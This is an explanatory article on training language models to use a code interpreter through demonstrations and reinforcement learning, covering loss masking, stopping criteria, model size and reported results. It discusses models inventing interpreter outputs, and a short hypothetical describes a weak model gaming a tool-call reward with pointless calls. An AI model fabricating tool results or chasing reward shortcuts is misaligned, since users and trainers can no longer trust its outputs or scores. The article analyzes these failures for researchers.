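DART uses computation instead of annotators. Each round of branching has to wait for the previous one, which the paper acknowledges slows training. The method also requires reinforcement learning, and Li, Tang and colleagues did not have enough computing power to do that with a 32B model on four servers with eight GPUs each. The DART paper tests the method only on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A developer could instead use high-entropy positions to build a stored set of demonstrations, but none of these studies tried it.

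The failed attempt to automate the annotators' work is the result most likely to be out of date. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were released around the start of 2025, and current models are much stronger. A developer could easily test one of them by asking it to mark the faulty steps in the 30 problems and comparing its choices with the annotators'.

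## What does a model learn from the demonstrations, and what can it lose?

Fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches the student to use the interpreter. The student also copies the teacher's bad habits, and it can lose some of its ability to reason without a tool.

### The mask on interpreter output

A demonstration contains text that the student will have to write itself and text that the interpreter will supply. Developers usually train only on the student's part. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), a project that trains models to work on images by writing code, gives the objective as

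$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives to that token. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for reasoning, programs and answers, and 0 for anything the interpreter returned. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also divide the sum by the number of unmasked tokens, which stops a long demonstration from outweighing a short one.

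Here is an invented demonstration that treats each piece of text as a single token.

| Token | Written by | Student's probability | Negative log-probability | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiply:" | Model | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| `print(48271 * 6953)` | Model | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 335628263 | Interpreter | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 |
| "Answer:" | Model | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 335628263 | Model | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 |

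The loss is 8.85 without the mask and 1.94 with it. Without the mask, 78% of the loss comes from the interpreter's output, which the student never has to write. To predict that output exactly, the student would have to compute the product itself. It can't reliably multiply such numbers, so it learns the easier pattern that a nine-digit number follows a program like this one. A working sandbox hides the fault, because the real output arrives before the student can write its own. Without a sandbox, the student continues past the program and writes a plausible number.

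The mask excludes the interpreter's output from the loss, but the output stays in the context. The student gives the final answer a probability of 0.9 only because it can copy the number from two tokens earlier, and training on that answer teaches it to use what the interpreter returned. The outputs therefore have to be real, even though the student isn't trained to predict them.

In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a language model add code and simulated outputs to solutions written in prose, as in ReTool, but they then ran every program and replaced the simulated outputs with real ones. Another model checked that the surrounding text still made sense, and they dropped the examples that failed or turned them back into prose. They also added a small number of examples in which a program fails and the teacher diagnoses the error, repairs the code and runs it again.

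Mistakes in the mask are easy to miss. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training models, Verma (2026) warns that if tool outputs are left unmasked, the loss falls smoothly even while the model is learning to invent them. The opposite mistake is to mask everything, which can happen with Qwen3.5. Its conversation template lacks the markers that TRL, a widely used training library, needs to find the model's own text. When a developer tells TRL to train only on that text, it either stops with an error or produces a mask of all zeros, so the student learns nothing. Verma recommends checking that the mask contains some ones, that it is zero throughout every tool result, and that one decoded example looks right to a human reader.

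### Form, then substance, then noise

Cheng and colleagues describe three stages in the fine-tuning of their 4B and 30B students. At first the student learns only the form of a tool trajectory. It makes many calls and retries after errors, but its accuracy falls. Next it learns the substance, and its calls start to help it solve problems. Finally it learns the teacher's noise, which presumably means quirks such as needless steps and repeated checks.

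One of their trajectories shows how badly the first stage can go. The task was to count the regions that ten planes divide space into, six through the faces of a cube and four through the faces of a tetrahedron. The student began with sensible calls that worked out the planes' equations. Around its 48th call, it used a tool name that the sandbox did not recognise, and it took the error to mean that SciPy, a scientific library, might be missing. It imported SciPy successfully, then repeated the failing call, and continued this cycle for more than 80 calls in a row. When it had no calls left, it listed combinations of planes in prose until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens.

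The student had learned to try again after an error, but not how to work out what the error was. The 4B and 30B students went through similar stages on the same data, but the 4B student was more likely to write answers that hit the length limit.

### When to stop training

Training loss is a poor guide to when the student has learned enough. It measures how well the student predicts the next token when all the text before it comes from the teacher, so it doesn't measure what the student does after its own mistakes. In an invented example, the student gives the correct tool name a probability of 99% at each call and never recovers from a wrong one. This adds only 0.01 to the loss per call, which nobody would notice. But over 30 calls, about as many as the fine-tuned 4B student makes per attempt, 26% of attempts would go wrong.

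The loss also keeps falling in the noise stage, because copying the teacher's quirks reduces it just as copying the teacher's reasoning does.

Cheng and colleagues instead choose when to stop by looking at pass@k and response length. Pass@k shows how many problems are within the student's reach. Two versions of a student could both succeed in half of their attempts but differ in pass@4. If version A has a 50% chance of solving every problem, its pass@4 is 94%. If version B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, its pass@4 is 50%. Version A is the better starting point for reinforcement learning, which needs at least one correct attempt at a problem to learn from. Response length helps detect when the student starts to loop or pad its answers, and this check matters most for the 4B student.

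Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found independent support for this rule. They trained hundreds of models on mathematics in prose, without tools, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Mistral-NeMo-12B's score after fine-tuning kept rising for up to four epochs (passes through the data), but fine-tuning for more than two epochs did not improve its score after reinforcement learning. With a Qwen3 model, more fine-tuning lowered the final score. In one set of Llama3-8B runs, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

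Pass@k at a large k and the loss on examples held out of training were both better predictors. When a student overfits, held-out loss eventually rises while training loss keeps falling. Held-out loss is therefore the better loss to monitor, though Kang and colleagues did not test it on tool use.

No single number of epochs works as a rule either. Cheng and colleagues chose 12 epochs for the 4B student and 8 for the 30B student. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stopped at 3 to prevent overfitting, and ReTool used 2. The projects differ in models, data and learning rates, so the counts don't transfer from one to another.

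### Losing the ability to reason without a tool

Before fine-tuning, the 4B student scored 54.3% on BeyondAIME when it reasoned in prose. After Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on 32,000 demonstrations that all used the tool, its score without the tool fell to 34.1%, and 44% of its answers hit the token limit. Without a sandbox, the student still wrote programs and made up their outputs, as in the problem about sums of signed powers of two.

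Masking the outputs doesn't necessarily prevent this. With masking, the student doesn't train on predicting results, but it still learns to write a program whenever it has something to compute. The masked loss doesn't train what the student writes right after the program, and in ordinary text a program is often followed by its output, so the student may write an output itself.

The remedy was to mix text-only solutions into the training set. The student's score without the tool recovered to 49.0%, and only 19% of its answers hit the limit. Its scores with the tool stayed about the same on both BeyondAIME and HMMT. The mixture probably works because the student learns to choose between two ways of reasoning based on whether the prompt describes the tool.

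Most of the damage seems to have come from answers that never finished. If unfinished answers count as wrong, the student trained only on tool use got about 61% of its finished answers right (34.1 out of 56), and the student trained on the mixture got about 60% (49.0 out of 81). These similar rates may be partly a coincidence, because the two students finished different sets of problems, and the ones a looping student manages to finish are probably easier.

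With the mixture, the student ended about five points below its starting score. After reinforcement learning on problems presented both with and without the tool, the finished 4B model scored 58.5% without the tool.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies the case in which a model calls a tool correctly, gets nothing usable back and states a value anyway. Fine-tuning on tool demonstrations may not be the only cause of this fabrication, since *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that training a model to reason better also increases tool hallucination.

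A program helps a model very little if the model can't run it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which 4B and 30B thinking models first solved a step with the interpreter. The researchers then left the successful program and its output in the context but told the models they could not run any more code. The 4B model solved 0.2% of problems and the 30B model 0.4%, and letting them revise their answers didn't help.

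Some models learn to use a tool and still do as well without it. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained models with a method that assigns credit separately to each segment of an attempt. Without tools, they matched the models they started from on standard benchmarks. When the researchers replaced the tool's output with garbled text, accuracy on a question-answering test fell only mildly, by 7.5 points for the 7B model and 8.0 points for the 3B model. That tool retrieved text, and the training method was different, so the result doesn't show that code demonstrations can be equally harmless.

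Developers can also keep the teacher's reasoning out of the loss. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) compares two fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B. One was trained on everything the model would write, and the other only on tool calls and final answers, with the reasoning masked. The second copy gave better answers. Copying a teacher's reasoning may therefore somewhat harm a student that already reasons well, while copying the teacher's tool calls does not.

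### Which features of a demonstration help

Chen, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on 6,500 GPT-4o trajectories that covered 107 kinds of reasoning and planning tasks. They then changed the training set in several ways.

- Adding an equal number of trajectories with wrong answers lowered accuracy and made the results less stable.
- Collecting all the trajectories with one generic prompt, instead of prompts that encouraged different uses of code, also lowered accuracy.
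- Accuracy dropped again when they stopped favouring trajectories with several rounds of code.

Training on the same number of all-prose or single-program solutions produced smaller gains, especially on kinds of task not in the training set.

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues looked for helpful reasoning habits by comparing three models of about the same size. The strongest, Qwen3-8B, checked its results, set subgoals and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its responses. It backtracked in 44%, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two. The models come from different families and differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that these habits cause success, so the researchers also tried to teach them to models.

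Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 2,000 of ReTool's demonstrations to show all four habits, and the 1,915 with correct answers were kept. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Student | Before fine-tuning | ReTool's demonstrations | Rewritten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.7% | 33.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.2% | 33.1% | 35.2% |
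| Qwen3-8B | 51.8% | 52.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | not given | 42.5% | 45.4% |

The rewritten demonstrations raised the scores of both Qwen2.5 models by two to three points but lowered Qwen3-8B's by seven. Qwen3-8B is the only student in the table that had already learned to reason at length. Even ReTool's original demonstrations had mixed effects on it, raising its MATH500 score from 73.7% to 88.2% but lowering its AIME 2025 score from 37.9% to 27.3%. Training on either set made its answers much shorter. The base version of the same model, which had not been trained to reason this way, gained from the rewriting. Together with the results for masked reasoning, this suggests that demonstrations can teach a weak reasoner new habits but may overwrite better ones in a strong reasoner.

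The gains are hard to attribute to the four habits because Claude is a stronger model than the one that wrote the originals, and anything it rewrote might have been clearer. Having Claude rewrite a second set without instructions about habits would separate the two effects. The rewriting also increased backtracking by only three percentage points, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about that habit. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also list results for a 3B model, but these are identical to the figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probably because of a copying error.

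### Choosing between kinds of code

A student also has to learn which kind of program suits a problem. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label the solutions of their finished 30B model by the main purpose of the code:

- **Empirical discovery:** the program works out small cases to reveal a pattern.
- **Algorithmic search:** it goes through a large set of possibilities or solves an optimisation problem.
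- **Computation offloading:** it does exact arithmetic or algebra that the model has already set up.
- **Conjecture verification:** it checks something the model has already derived.

The model used code more often to explore problems than to do exact arithmetic. In one solution, to add up all the whole numbers up to 1,997 with a certain property, it searched for small examples, found 16, identified regular families among them and then reasoned about those families. Even much larger models may not use code this way without being taught. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-235B-Thinking calls Python only to confirm its own reasoning.

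Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When*, tried to teach models directly to choose between two ways of using code. In the calculator pattern, the model reasons in prose and uses code for arithmetic or checks, while in the algorithmic pattern it turns the whole problem into a program. One of their examples asks for the first ten-digit prime in the decimal digits of π. A model that checked one group of digits per call ran out of context, while a single program that scanned the digits found 5926535897.

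Their other main example is less convincing. A program that computed 1000!/(800! × 2!) directly failed with an overflow error, and simplifying the fraction first avoided it. But the error came from Python's ordinary division, which produces a decimal number of limited size, so integer division would have avoided it without any change of pattern.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 10,000 mathematics problems in both patterns and marked one solution to each as more suitable. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5B model on both versions of 90% of the problems, then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred version of each pair more probable relative to the other. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the number of answers containing code rose from 8 after fine-tuning to 15 after preference optimisation, and the number of those that were correct rose from 2 to 8.

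The rise from 8 to 15, or 26.7% to 50.0%, is a gain in the use of code, though the paper describes it as a gain in accuracy. The reported scores also leave out correct answers reached in prose, so a model would improve on this measure by switching from prose to code on problems it could already solve. The results therefore don't show whether the student became better at mathematics.

The training set also has the problem that masking is meant to prevent. Gemini wrote both the programs and their outputs, and the loss covers every token of the response, so the student trained on outputs that Gemini had predicted.

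The labels for the more suitable pattern are Gemini's judgments. GPT-5 chose the same pattern in 98 of 100 cases, but this agreement does not show that the chosen pattern solves more problems. Running both versions of each solution and comparing their answers with the known answer would test the labels directly.

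## Why is tool use harder to teach to smaller models?

Chen and colleagues gave an interpreter to a 32B model but not to any smaller model. They explain that using tools can be challenging for smaller models, particularly when instruction data or computing power is limited. In their earlier work, large models learned long reasoning from very few examples, while small models struggled. They add that using an interpreter requires writing accurate programs that run, which small models find hard.

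Their project also produced a 1.5B reasoning model, but it reasoned entirely in prose. They made the claim to explain a design choice, so the evidence for or against it has to come from studies that trained small student models.

### The same lesson at 32B and at 1.5B

Li, Tang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They separately distilled two 32B models that used an interpreter, one trained on opening-sentence examples and one on targeted prefixes, into R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using 10,000 examples and six epochs. The scores are averages over their five mathematics test sets.

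| Student | Training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, opening sentence | 800 | 77.5% | 81.8% |
| 32B, targeted prefixes | 830 | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| 1.5B, opening sentence | 10,000 | 48.1% | 50.5% |
| 1.5B, targeted prefixes | 10,000 | 48.1% | 51.2% |

The 32B model gained about four points from roughly 800 examples. The 1.5B model gained two to three points from twelve times as many, although it had far more wrong answers left to fix. About half of its gain came from one test set, OlympiadBench. This is good evidence that tool use is harder to teach to smaller models, but the 1.5B models also had weaker teachers, since they learned from the 32B models, which had learned from R1.

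The small students did learn to call the tool. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B student of the targeted model wrote code in about 86% of its responses, with an average of 4.4 programs in each. Like its teacher, it also used fewer tokens. Its correct answers averaged 4,711 tokens, against 8,862 for the other 1.5B student. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer, it solved 22.7% of the problems, compared with 12.1% for the model it started from. Tool use helped most when tokens were limited, but it let the students solve few new problems.

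Li, Tang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning barely raised the 1.5B models' pass@k at large k. They conclude that it taught the models the format and basic tool use but didn't improve their reasoning. Fine-tuning didn't raise the 32B models' pass@k at large k either, and they all levelled off at 93.3% on AIME 2024. But those models had little room to improve, so the two results aren't quite comparable. Only reinforcement learning raised the small models' scores much, to averages of 58.3% and 56.4%.

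### Four sizes, one set of demonstrations

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, giving the same demonstrations to Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved 2,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 factual questions by alternating thoughts, Python programs and their outputs, and it could also search Wikipedia. The team kept the trajectories with correct answers and fine-tuned each student on them for two epochs, with the tool outputs masked. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the students on the teacher's prose solutions.

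They report scores on four mathematics tests and four factual ones. The table averages only the mathematics tests, which are the ones that depend on the interpreter.

| Student | Prose, prompted | Code, prompted | Prose, fine-tuned | Code, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39.5% | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.7% |
| 3B | 33.6% | 15.9% | 32.3% | 33.1% |
| 1.5B | 25.3% | 8.1% | 26.1% | 27.4% |
| 0.5B | 14.8% | 2.1% | 15.1% | 16.5% |

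With only a prompt, working with code lowered the 7B model's score by four points, cut the 3B model's score by more than half, and left the 0.5B model's score near zero. After fine-tuning, the three smaller students scored slightly higher with code than with prose, and the 7B student scored slightly lower. By this measure, small models were no harder to teach, but they started from a much worse position.

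This seems to contradict the results at 32B and 1.5B, but the students differed. The Qwen2.5 models write short solutions and had at most five steps in which to use the tool. The 1.5B model of Li, Tang and colleagues already reasoned at length and did fairly well without programs, so it had to fit them into a long chain of thought. The small gains in both studies also suggest that a small student can learn to use an interpreter without getting much better at mathematics.

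### Programs that don't run

The first possible cause is weak code writing, which Chen and colleagues named. Kang, Jeong and colleagues found that smaller students tend to write a larger share of invalid programs, which either don't parse or fail when run. During reinforcement learning, about 78% of the programs written by the 1.5B student trained on opening-sentence examples ran without an error.

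Kang, Jeong and colleagues conclude that knowledge of code is not the critical bottleneck. They tried a student specialised in code, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which should have done better if weak code writing were the main obstacle. They also tried a code-specialised teacher. The four pairings of general and specialised students and teachers all scored between 30.3% and 30.7% on the mathematics tests.

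The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Every student sampled eight candidate programs at each step and discarded those that failed, which removed most of the errors that a better programmer would have avoided. Running the same four pairings with one program per step would show whether the specialised student writes better code.

### Short programs and long ones

Errors also do more damage in long programs. Suppose each token has a chance $\varepsilon$ of breaking the program, and the model rewrites the whole program until it runs. For a program of $n$ tokens, the expected number of tokens written is

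$$\frac{n}{(1-\varepsilon)^n}$$

The program lengths below are averages that Cheng and colleagues measured for two teachers, 325 tokens for MiniMax-M2.7 and 137 for gpt-oss-120b. The error rates are invented. The last column divides 325 tokens of code into pieces of 137.

| Chance of a fatal error per token | One program of 325 tokens | The same code in pieces of 137 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 450 tokens | 370 tokens |
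| 1% | 8,500 tokens | 1,300 tokens |

A strong model needs little extra work to write one long program instead of several short pieces. A model that makes ten times as many errors needs more than six times as much work for the long program as for the short pieces. Real models repair code instead of starting over, and many errors produce a wrong number rather than a crash, but the extra work still grows faster with program length for the weaker model.

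Cheng and colleagues tested whether the way a teacher uses the tool affects what a 4B student can learn. Their two candidate teachers were almost equally accurate with the tool but used it differently. gpt-oss-120b wrote many short programs that built on variables from earlier calls. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote fewer, longer programs that repeated their definitions each time, as if the sandbox kept nothing between calls.

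They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 16,000 trajectories from each teacher and tested both on BeyondAIME.

| Teacher | Teacher's average program | Student's calls per attempt | Student's average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 137 tokens | 29.3 | 37,200 tokens |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 325 tokens | 1.2 | 68,300 tokens |

The student of gpt-oss-120b was also more accurate. Cheng and colleagues offer three explanations. A 4B model writes short, single-purpose programs more reliably than long ones. Frequent small calls let it explore a few cases and reason from the results, whereas a long program requires it to plan the whole computation in prose first. Reusing variables also saves tokens.

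They also say that long programs lead to repeated debugging until the budget runs out. This explanation doesn't fit well with the student making only 1.2 calls per attempt. Most of its 68,300 tokens must have been prose, or code that it never ran. If its finished answers were as long as the teacher's average of 27,400 tokens, about three quarters of its attempts must have reached the 80,000-token limit. It seems more accurate to say that the student plans at length and never gets to the program.

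The teachers differ in more than the length of their programs. MiniMax-M2.7 skipped the interpreter on about a third of problems, so many of its demonstrations may have contained no code, and its prose was longer and in a different style. A cleaner test would merge gpt-oss-120b's short programs into long ones without changing the prose. The experiment shows that a 4B model learns more from short programs, but it didn't include a larger student, and a 30B model might too.

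### Unfamiliar formats and overwritten skills

Another possible cause is that small models have had too little practice with tool formats. The failures of the prompted students support this. Kang, Jeong and colleagues report that those below 7B often wrote incorrect code or code that the software could not parse. Training on at most 3,000 demonstrations then raised the 3B model's mathematics score from 15.9% to 33.1%. That is far too little training to teach a model to program from scratch, so its main problem was probably unfamiliarity with the format.

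Large models also do worse in an unfamiliar format. The 32B teacher scored 79.2% on MATH500 in prose and 69.2% with code. Qwen2.5 models had trained heavily on such problems in prose, and the code format differed from that training. After fine-tuning, the 3B student scored 54.0% with code, still below the 62.8% it had scored in prose before fine-tuning. It improved on other tests, most of all on arithmetic with large numbers.

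A small model may also lack the capacity to keep its old skills while it adds new ones. The best evidence for this is the 4B student of Cheng and colleagues, whose accuracy without the tool fell 20 points after training only on tool demonstrations. However, they give no matching figure for the 30B student, so we can't tell whether the 4B model's size caused the loss. Text-only examples restored most of the lost accuracy. After reinforcement learning, the 4B model's average score without the tool was 3.5 points above where it started, and the 30B model's was 5.7 points above. The 4B model was evidently large enough to hold both skills, at least when the training data covered both.

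### Overfitting and reward shortcuts

Small students could also overfit, memorising the demonstrations instead of learning from them. There is little evidence for this, and some evidence against it. Cheng and colleagues' 4B student needed more epochs than their 30B student to learn to use the tool well, although it was also more likely to write until it hit the length limit.

Weak models are probably more prone to reward shortcuts in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for any tool call (invented figures). A model that solves half its problems gets an average of 0.5 for correct answers, so the bonus is minor. A model that solves 2% gets only 0.02, and it can get five times as much by making a pointless call every time. Cheng and colleagues give no reward for tool calls, partly to avoid this. They use problems that are hard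 to solve in prose, so that useful calls are rewarded through correct answers.

None of these studies trained several sizes of model with the same flawed reward, so the argument remains plausible rather than tested.

### Borrowing the first thought

Kang, Jeong and colleagues tried to fix the demonstrations. They noticed that the 32B teacher began with a plan when prompted to reason step by step ("To solve this problem, we need to identify..."), but went straight to execution when prompted to act as an agent ("I will calculate the sum..."). They suspected that the teacher lost accuracy when it used code because it skipped the plan.

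Their remedy, the *first-thought prefix*, works as follows:

1. The teacher receives the problem with a step-by-step prompt and writes the first step of a prose solution.
2. The software puts that step at the start of the teacher's first thought as an agent.
3. The teacher completes the thought, writes a program, and carries on with the interpreter to an answer.
4. The student trains on the whole trajectory, and nobody inserts a prefix when the student is in use.

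Suppose a problem asks how many integers from 1 to 1,000 are squares but not cubes. The agent might naturally begin, "I will loop over the numbers and count." The borrowed opening might be "We need to find the squares that are also cubes, which are the sixth powers." The program can then subtract the three sixth powers from the 31 squares. The prefix here pushes a model that rushes into code towards planning, whereas *START* used an injected prefix to push a model that reasoned in prose towards code.

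The table gives the same mathematics averages as before. The last column adds a second remedy, voting on each program.

| Student | Code, fine-tuned | With first-thought prefix | With prefix and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 37.7% | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| 3B | 33.1% | 32.7% | 37.1% |
| 1.5B | 27.4% | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| 0.5B | 16.5% | 17.3% | 20.3% |

The prefix helped the 7B student most. It did not help the 3B student on average, though that student did better on the hardest problems in MATH500. The 3B student did worse in precalculus, where many problems need an identity rather than a calculation. On factual questions, the prefix made students search less. Kang, Jeong and colleagues think that an opening full of factual statements encourages a small model to rely on its own memory, which is a poor source.

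### Voting on each program

The voting method, *self-consistent action generation*, handles invalid code while the student is in use. At each step, the student writes eight versions of its next thought and program. The software runs them all, discards any that fail, and keeps one with the most common output. If a student's programs run without errors 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent, all eight would fail less than once in a thousand steps.

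Voting helped the 3B and 0.5B students most. The 3B student's AIME score doubled from 7 of 90 problems (7.8%) to 14 (15.6%). But voting doesn't train the student, and it requires eight programs at every step. Voting on the final answers of prose solutions can use the same budget. When the team compared the two methods at 3B, prose with voting scored higher on MATH500 and code with voting scored higher on AIME.

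Kang, Jeong and colleagues conclude that their students match prose-trained models of the next size up. This is true of the average over all eight tests, where the 0.5B student scored 21.9% and the prose-trained 1.5B model scored 21.2%. But four of those tests consist of factual questions, for which the students could search Wikipedia. On mathematics alone, the 0.5B student scored 20.3% even with both remedies, compared with 26.1% for the prose-trained 1.5B model. The 1.5B and 3B students also scored lower in mathematics than the prose-trained models of the next size up.

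### An editor in place of prose

Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, went further and removed the prose altogether. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to repair broken Python programs. The model receives the program with numbered lines and its test results, and answers with a single editing command: add a line, replace a line, replace a word, delete a line, or exit. The editor applies the change, reruns the tests and shows the new state. The researchers call the resulting record a *Chain-of-Edits*.

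Reasoning by editing a program in a text editor was expected to suit small models because each turn takes only a few tokens, the editor keeps track of the program, and every edit can earn its own reward. A model that reasons in prose gets its reward only after hundreds or thousands of tokens.

The team made 35,223 demonstrations without a teacher. A script takes a correct program, damages it one to five times, each time in a way that a single command can undo, and then reverses the steps to demonstrate the repair. In one printed example, a program that counts divisors has a misspelt variable and two stray function headers, one of them in place of a missing line, and three edits repair it. Unlike most developers, the team also trained the models to predict the editor's output. This is less risky than predicting an interpreter's output, because the edit directly determines the next version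 of the program.

The models then trained with reinforcement learning on harder cases, which were incorrect programs written by an 8B model. The table shows the share of 1,317 such programs that each model repaired.

| Model | Editor, after training | Prose reasoning, fine-tuned | Direct answer, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3B | 13.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Llama 8B | 21.7% | 23.3% | 33.4% |

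The editor multiplied the 1B model's score by six and doubled the 3B model's, but the trained 8B model did much worse than the same model answering directly. A strict format helped the models that could barely do the task, but it seems to have kept the 8B model from using what it already knew.

The comparison with prose favours the editor models. The prose models were trained on s1K, a small set of general reasoning problems with long solutions, and had no reinforcement learning. The editor models were trained on tens of thousands of demonstrations of code repair, followed by reinforcement learning on the kind of task used in the test. The prose models also had to finish within 2,048 tokens. A prose model trained on the same repairs would have made the comparison fairer. The reversal is also uncertain, because the 8B model was instruction-tuned and compressed to four bits, while the two smaller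 models were neither.

The experiment does show that, on a single GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, a 1B model can learn to operate an interactive tool whose commands it had never seen. Like the 4B student of gpt-oss-120b, it learned with short actions and immediate feedback.

### A small model with a strong start

Cheng and colleagues' finished 4B model scored 96.7% on AIME 2025 with an interpreter, while Chen and colleagues' 32B model had averaged 64.17% on the same competition. Across five benchmarks, the 4B model scored 14.0 points higher than its starting model did without tools, and the 30B model gained 14.8 points. The original claim no longer holds as a statement about what small models can learn.

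Chen and colleagues said that tool use was hard for small models particularly when data and computing power were limited. That qualification fits the 4B model better, because its developers had plenty of both. They built their training sets from about 65,000 trajectories generated by a strong teacher model, chose problems and programs that suited the student, and ran reinforcement learning on 64 high-end GPUs. Chen and colleagues had 800 examples from R1.

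The 4B model was also already strong before any of this training, despite its few parameters. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 82.5% on AIME 2025 when reasoning in prose, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model that Chen and colleagues started from, scored 51.67%. Ability at the start may therefore matter more than size. Even the 30B model is effectively smaller than its name suggests, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 4B model does.

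## What does reinforcement learning add to the demonstrations?

Fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches a model the basics of calling the interpreter, but only by imitating finished examples. Developers therefore usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning, where the model runs its own programs in a live interpreter and is rewarded for correct answers. The model has to deal with the results of those programs, including the ones that crash.

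Most of these projects use GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model makes eight attempts at a problem. If only one is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and the main purpose of the demonstrations is to produce one.

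### Gains for a 32B model

Feng and colleagues measured the two stages of ReTool separately, starting from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Demonstrations with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Demonstrations in prose, then 1,080 steps of reinforcement learning in prose | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Demonstrations with code, then 400 steps of reinforcement learning with the interpreter | 67.0% | 49.3% |

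Reinforcement learning added 26 points on AIME 2024 and 15 on AIME 2025 to the scores reached with demonstrations alone. The model with the interpreter also needed far fewer training steps than the model that reasoned only in prose, although each step takes longer when programs have to run. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) measured 118 seconds per step without tool calls and 237 seconds with one call per attempt.

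A stronger starting model gained much less. Feng and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which already reasoned at length, and the trained model scored 72.5% on AIME 2024 and 54.3% on AIME 2025. Li, Tang and colleagues tested the same starting model without a tool, and it scored 72.9% and 59.0%. The two teams used different sampling settings, which could hide a small gain, but not one as large as the 26 points in the table.

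The model's use of code also changed. By the end of training, about 98% of its answers contained a program, the programs had nearly five times as many lines, and the first program came earlier in the answer. The average answer shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, probably because code replaced long calculations in prose.

The model also learned to repair its programs, although the demonstrations were not designed to teach this. In one solution, a program failed because it called an undefined function, `greedy()`. The model then wrote that the definitions had to be in the same script and produced a version that ran. Feng and colleagues counted such repairs roughly, by looking for words like "oops" and "wait" between a failed program and the next one. The count peaked early in training and then fell, as the model made fewer mistakes that needed repair.

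### Raising the ceiling of a 1.5B model

Fine-tuning barely changed the pass@k of the 1.5B students that Li, Tang and colleagues trained, even at large k. Reinforcement learning raised it at every k, and most at small k. The models could solve some problems they could not solve before, but the larger effect was that they more often solved problems they had solved only occasionally.

The team had a model attempt 20,000 problems eight times each and trained on 1,000 of those it solved exactly once. In a separate comparison of problem difficulty, training on problems solved seven times out of eight gave the fastest early progress but the lowest peak, while training on problems solved once out of eight took longer but ended highest. Increasing the number of problems from 1,000 to 5,000 or 20,000 did not raise the peak.

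Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between the two students in the number of programs per answer. The student trained on targeted prefixes fell from 4.4 to about 3.5, while the student trained on opening-sentence examples rose from 1.9 to about 2.7. They still differed after reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations still had an influence.

### The checkpoint it starts from

Cheng and colleagues tested how much the fine-tuning stage affects the results of reinforcement learning. They saved their 30B model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of fine-tuning and trained each version further with the same reinforcement learning setup. The versions from epochs 1 and 16 lost accuracy during reinforcement learning and did not recover, while the version from epoch 8 kept improving.

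The model trained for one epoch failed because it had learned to call the tool often but not well, and reinforcement learning amplified its bad calls along with the good ones. The failure after 16 epochs is more surprising, because that version had a higher pass@1 than the one from epoch 8. Choosing the most accurate checkpoint would therefore have led to a collapse.

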